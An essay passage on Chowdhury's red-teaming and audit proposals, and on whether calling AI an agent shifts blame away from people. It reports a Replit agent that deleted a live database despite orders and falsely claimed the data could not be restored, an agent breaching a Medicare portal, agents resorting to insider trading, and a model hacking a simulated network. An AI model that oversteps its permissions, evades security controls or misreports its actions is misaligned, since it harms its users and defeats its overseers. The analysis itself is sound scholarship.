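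One of their criticisms is that crowds with little time choose whatever is easy to break, so harder problems may go untested. The DEF CON figures mostly support this. The credit card and maths tasks together attracted 4,018 conversations, or 23% of the total, while misinformation about citizens' rights, which could keep someone from voting, attracted 275. When few people try a task, a lack of successful attacks is very weak evidence that the model has no flaw, because each failed attempt shows only that one person did not find a flaw in the time available.

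Feffer and colleagues also proposed questions that organisers should answer, including who is in charge of fixing the problems and how anyone will check that the fix worked. The organisers of the next year's contest at DEF CON came closer to answering these. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the August 2024 event. A panel from OLMo's own safety program ruled on each proposed change to the model's documentation and paid people whose findings justified one. Everyone knew whose model it was and who had to respond, although changing the documentation only warns people about a flaw and doesn't remove it.

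Later research has not produced the missing definition. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and is only a small part of what safety requires. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners still defined the work according to their own training. Those from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, saw it as exploration, while language-processing specialists saw it as classification. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance found that red teaming works better while a system is in development. If they are right, a public contest on finished chatbots comes rather late, although they also found that such exercises teach people about the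 limits of AI.

### What Chowdhury asked of government

Companies joined the DEF CON contest voluntarily. In her December 2023 testimony, Chowdhury asked Congress to give trusted outside testers secure access to models, and to protect red teaming and bias bounties in law. Testers need protection because making a system misbehave can break its terms of use. She also asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency she wanted to set standards for such tests.

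Her most demanding proposal was for AI that federal agencies use in high-risk situations. An agency would first have to ask whether the system did better than spending the same money on improving the existing process. It would also have to measure whether the system achieved its purpose, beyond saving time, and plan how to find bias by testing in realistic conditions. The model for this was *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the 1971 Supreme Court case about aptitude tests that kept Black workers out of jobs. Under *Griggs*, an employer can be liable for a discriminatory test even if it didn't intend to discriminate. This standard suits Chowdhury's case because an auditor can measure a disparity much more easily than a motive.

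She had made related requests in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with Kat Duffy. She called "clear definitions of algorithmic auditing" and legal protection for outside assessors and ethical hackers "mission critical". She also described a "broken feedback loop" between the public, government and companies, and recommended structured public feedback, her general term for methods such as red teaming and bias bounties.

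Some of this briefly became policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies building the most advanced models to red team them and report the results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How much access an auditor needs

Chowdhury also told Duffy that she was interviewing people who evaluate models. They wanted a secure way to send queries to a model, data to test it with, information about how it was used, and the freedom to design their own measures. None of them asked for the model's data or code, which she called "concerning" because regulators and companies so often argue about those. It isn't clear whether she thought the evaluators were asking for too little or the regulators were arguing over the wrong thing.

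Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give reasons to think that the evaluators were asking for too little. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access to the model's internal workings allows stronger attacks and lets auditors retrain the model slightly to check for harmful abilities that normally stay hidden. The researchers add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

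*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include querying, the more modest method, because it works on any kind of model and shows how the system will behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since this one treats black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

The Twitter audits suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. An outsider who uploaded enough photos could have discovered that the crop favoured white women over Black men, but would have needed the underlying scores to learn that near-ties were part of the reason. The political study required the control group, which only Twitter had.

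This matters for Chowdhury's argument because she wants to trace harms to the people who caused them. Queries to a lending model can show which applicants it rejects, but an auditor needs the company's records to find out who set the cutoff or approved the training data. The evaluators' request for information about how a model is used is a small step toward that access.

Companies have begun to share more with outside researchers, on their own terms. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside research groups analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with the company's Claude models in 2026 and were free to publish inconvenient results. Anthropic kept the right to review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people break its rules. The researchers studied real use, which a contest like DEF CON's can only imitate,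 but they needed Anthropic's agreement to do so.

### From testing to repair

Finding a flaw in an AI system does little good if only its manufacturer may fix it. In her 2024 TED talk, *Your right to repair AI systems*, Chowdhury proposed ways for everyone to report problems with AI systems, patch them or even retrain them. She borrowed the idea from the campaign to let people repair their own phones and other electronics.

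The proposal requires more access than her interviewees wanted. Anyone can report a problem with a chatbot, but retraining one requires a copy of the model or a service that lets customers adjust it. People who have downloaded a model can already retrain it if they have the skill and the computers. If a bank uses a model to turn someone down, that person has no copy to repair and would benefit more from a right to make the bank fix it.

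Chowdhury's recent work has concentrated on testing. Her company, Humane Intelligence PBC, builds "evaluation infrastructure" for generative AI, according to the notes for Future Around & Find Out. She dismissed most of the benchmarks that companies publish with new models as "basically spelling tests" there. The separate nonprofit sells red teaming events and evaluations designed for a particular use. Humane Intelligence counts more than 5,000 participants in its events so far and planned to release its software under an open-source licence in 2026. Selling evaluations funds work that volunteers could not sustain, but it also creates a conflict of interest common in auditing, because the client would prefer a favourable result.

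A government can fund this kind of testing instead. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a challenge with the nonprofit in which people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. Unlike the DEF CON results, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* identifies the four models, which came from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

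### Official tests of dangerous capabilities

In 2023 Chowdhury contrasted measurable harms with unproven catastrophes. That contrast is now harder to draw, because government institutes measure some of the abilities that could make a catastrophe possible. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network on their own. The institute had built the network without deliberately leaving a way in, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

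The conditions favoured the model. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. But the evaluation has most of what Chowdhury asks of an audit: a specified danger, a test that others can criticise, an examiner outside the company, and a named product whose maker can respond. It did better than the DEF CON contest on the last of these.

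Chowdhury has never entirely excluded such work. In her December 2023 testimony, she asked for the planned US AI Safety Institute to cover "broader considerations of future risks" alongside discrimination and other harms to society. In August 2023, she had suggested that GPT-4's failure in outside tests was reassuring. By the same reasoning, a later model's success in such tests must be a reason for concern.

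A break-in on a simulated network is still a different kind of evidence from Randal Reid's arrest. An auditor of police facial recognition can count people the technology has already harmed, while the institute measured what a model could do if someone let it. The institute also did not estimate the chance of human extinction, the subject of the 2023 statement. Such an estimate would also require judgements about who will use the models, what defences the models will meet and what they will do when nobody has told them to attack.

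## Does treating AI as an agent shift blame? Experiments, law and incidents to 2026

By 2026 Chowdhury was applying "moral outsourcing" to AI agents and to chatbots that talk about their feelings. She said on the podcast Future Around & Find Out that "AI isn't doing anything", and that people make the choice when a company lays someone off or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. *The Myth of AI Taking Your Job* (2026), an episode of the podcast Hello Monday, paraphrases her view: "AI didn't decide to reshape work. People did."

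Chowdhury is right about layoffs even when AI can do the work. A manager who replaces fifty clerks with software has a reason that managers lacked ten years ago, but could still have retrained the clerks or cut their hours. When the software can't do the work, the manager's excuse is also false. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, Chowdhury said that none of the chief executives who boasted about replacing staff with agents had met the expectations they set. She gave no figures, and it is hard to believe that none of them had.

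Cases of refused treatment are less simple, because an insurer may prefer to say that people made the decision. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer, claiming that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the coverage decisions. Chowdhury wants companies to say that people made the decisions, but UnitedHealth said so as a legal defence. Its statement does little to show who was responsible unless the reviewers had the time and authority to disagree with the software.

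In the Info-Tech interview, she also objected to chatbots that say "I feel" or "I understand". She said companies choose to build them that way, and that this makes people forget somebody built them. She has some evidence for this, since strangers who think an AI is alive email her about once a month. She found Anthropic guiltier than OpenAI, because it talks about its models' "intent" and has a team working on their welfare. She called all of this "theater".

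Anthropic says in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) that it should ask whether its models have experiences that matter, now that they can communicate, plan and pursue goals. It says there is no scientific consensus on the question and that it is deeply uncertain itself. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Chowdhury suspects a commercial motive, because a product that might be sentient sounds more impressive. She may be right, but a company can take a precaution for a model's sake without blaming the model for anything.

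### The deleted database

In the interview, Chowdhury illustrated moral outsourcing with a headline that an AI model had erased a company's database. She said nobody would write that a server had deleted data "by spontaneously combusting"; they would say that the product failed.

A case from July 2025 fits, though she did not name one herself. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit, which writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

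An account that treats the AI as the actor describes an agent that disobeyed an order, destroyed a customer's records and misled him about it. This leaves out Replit, which had given the agent the power to alter live data and had not separated that data from the copy used for development. It also leaves out Lemkin's decision to experiment on a database he cared about. The word "panicked" makes the omission worse because it invites sympathy without explaining what happened. The word came from a model trained on human writing and is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

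The incident can be described as a product failure in which Replit sold a coding tool without a lock on its customers' live data, and one customer lost his records. This version restores the company's role but omits that the agent had been told to stop and that it gave a false report afterwards. An engineer who heard only this version might improve the backups and never check whether the next agent obeys a stop order or reports truthfully.

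Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development and live databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Business Insider reported in its headline that Masad had apologised because the agent wiped the code and lied about it. In this case, at least, people described the agent as a liar and still expected its maker to apologise.

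### Blame for the maker

Wording can affect how much people blame each other. In an earlier experiment, readers blamed a restaurant guest more when she "toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether wording also affects blame when an AI is involved. They gave 122 American students one of two accounts of a chatbot called Dr. A.I., which recommended a dangerous cure that put several people in hospital and killed one. In the first, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the second, a company had designed the chatbot, which "generated" the recommendation. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

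The average rating for the company was 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording, a small difference in the opposite direction to Chowdhury's likely prediction. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that agent wording reduced the company's responsibility (p = 0.036). They argue that the averages were a poor guide because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so they used a statistical model that also took account of experience with AI. Such a model normally estimates the effect of wording at one particular level of experience, and that estimate need not match the overall difference between the groups. The finding may be real, but it is too fragile to show that agent wording leads everyone to hold companies less responsible. Both accounts also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which could have prompted students to blame it.

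Joo (2024) instead gave the AI a personality in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In one of three studies, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored important news. Some read a version that described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked Star Wars. These readers blamed the AI more, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, but did not blame the programmers, the company or the government significantly less.

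The company's share did fall in the two studies that made people divide 100% of the responsibility among everyone involved, but under that rule any increase in the AI's share had to come from someone else's. The rule doesn't determine whose share falls, so it is still of interest that the company's did and the programmers' did not. However, in the smaller study, with 101 people, the result only just passed a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The company also got more of the blame than the AI throughout.

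Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party more went with blaming the other less, whether the parties were people or machines. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* suggest that developers benefit little from this trade-off. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the theft as the AI. But participants knew about the skipped tests, while Chowdhury worries about readers who never hear of the developer.

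### Blame for the user

The same experiments show a much clearer effect on how much blame the person using the AI receives. When the user specified the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. That seems fair, since the second user had not asked for a crime. The user's blame fell again, to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. This second drop is harder to defend, because the user had done exactly the same thing.

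People who work alongside an AI can receive more of the blame for mistakes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people in total judged mistakes by two-member teams handling bank loans, such as discrimination against applicants. The stories didn't show which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This held even for participants who imagined being the employee themselves.

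Nyilasy and colleagues traced the effect to autonomy, because participants thought that the AI had less freedom to act and so blamed the human. This is a problem for Chowdhury, since people who hear that "AI isn't doing anything" may well conclude that the loan officer is responsible, even though the bank chose the software and the vendor trained it. The loan officer would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The studies did not measure blame for the vendor, so it is unclear whether its share would have gone up or down.

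Companies can also push responsibility towards users without pretending that the AI has a mind. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) points to the small notice telling people that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that they should check important information. The notice is honest and useful, but it leaves catching errors to the person least able to do it, who may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

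### Getting a machine to cheat

Moral outsourcing could also happen before any harm, if people have a machine do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting sixes. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

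About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report after a two, and about 50% of those who picked examples for it to learn from. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. This last figure may overstate the dishonesty, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the pattern across the four groups is strong, and the researchers found it again in a second study.

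The study by Köbis and colleagues supports Chowdhury's view that people use machines to distance themselves from a bad choice, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so by imagining a mind in the machine. Participants could profit from a lie without spelling it out by setting a dial, which has no personality. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, the study found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person.

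The agents' replies differed far more. Human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The people who refused gave up a bonus. A dishonest manager who replaces staff with software therefore no longer has employees who would refuse, whether or not the manager believes the software has a mind.

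*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) comes closer to Chowdhury's idea and lists "Moral Outsourcing" as a keyword. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they were willing to spend extra time. About 35% did, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Participants who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. Because participants chose for themselves, the two groups may have differed from the start. However, Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve the AI, presumably because they had more guilt to avoid.

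By contrast, in early results from RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, people who delegated the same kind of division to an AI chose more generously than people who decided alone, though delegation reduced cooperation in three other games. Whether delegating makes people more selfish evidently depends on the task and on how they give their instructions.

### What the law does with the excuse

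In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal heard an excuse close to the one Chowdhury describes. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said Moffatt could book a flight immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, explained on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That wording is his summary of the argument, and the airline may never have put it so bluntly. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

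Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped Air Canada. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and a company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would probably still have lost. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

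Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". For example, neither a bank sued over its AI lending software nor the software's vendor could use that defence.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff still has to prove the case, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company. If Lemkin had sued Replit under this law, the company could not have argued that the agent acted alone, but it could have asked why he gave an experimental tool access to his live records. The law also does not deal with contracts, and Chowdhury discussed on Future Around & Find Out how AI companies quietly rewrite their terms of service to avoid liability.

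A badly drafted law can make things harder for the person harmed. Chowdhury told Info-Tech Research Group that New York's audit rules for hiring algorithms were so weak that a child with a spreadsheet could pass them. An applicant who suspects discrimination now has to explain why a system that passed its official audit was unfair.

### When nobody gave the instruction

Chowdhury told Info-Tech that an AI agent is "simply executing a command", perhaps a poorly specified one. This is the weakest part of her case, because agents now take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm, told to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage and pushed up fares. They also cite tests in which language-model agents turned to insider trading while pursuing a profit. These actions could be described as executing a command,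 but nobody could have predicted them from the command alone.

Thinking about a system's goals does help predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance: you assume that the system has a goal, work out what it knows and can do, and expect it to take whatever step best serves the goal. Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from a website that blocks it. Someone who thinks of the agent as a tool will expect an error message, while someone who thinks of it as trying to get the file will expect it to look for another way in, and will limit its access before it starts. The second person is better prepared, whether or not the agent wants anything in the way people do.

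Chowdhury partly reasons like this herself. In the same interview she spoke of failing to ring-fence the technology's "bad decisions", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine does nothing. She likes AI agents and has one that emails her a daily list of cheap ebooks. But she thought it "insane" to let one bet with money from a bank account, and advised people to try something trivial first. That advice is sensible because an agent may do things its user never intended.

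In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The headline attributes the breach to OpenAI, and the government responded by planning tighter regulation, which can only bind people and companies. So public blame does not seem to have fallen only on the agent. However, new rules would not decide who is liable for what happened in June. The agent's goals also cannot explain the three months of silence, so investigators would have to ask who at OpenAI knew about the breach, and when.

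People can predict a machine's behaviour from its goals and still hold its maker responsible. Dog owners may say that the dog wanted to chase the postman, but they keep it on a lead because they know they are responsible if it bites him. Chowdhury's objection is sound when a company cites the agent's goal and explains no further, but it is mistaken if it stops engineers from asking what the agent was trying to do.

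Describing an agent's goals can even strengthen the case against its maker, because it narrows Matthias's responsibility gap and weakens a defence that AB 316 still allows, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A company that knows its agents will look for ways around security controls has foreseen that kind of breach. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have expected another.
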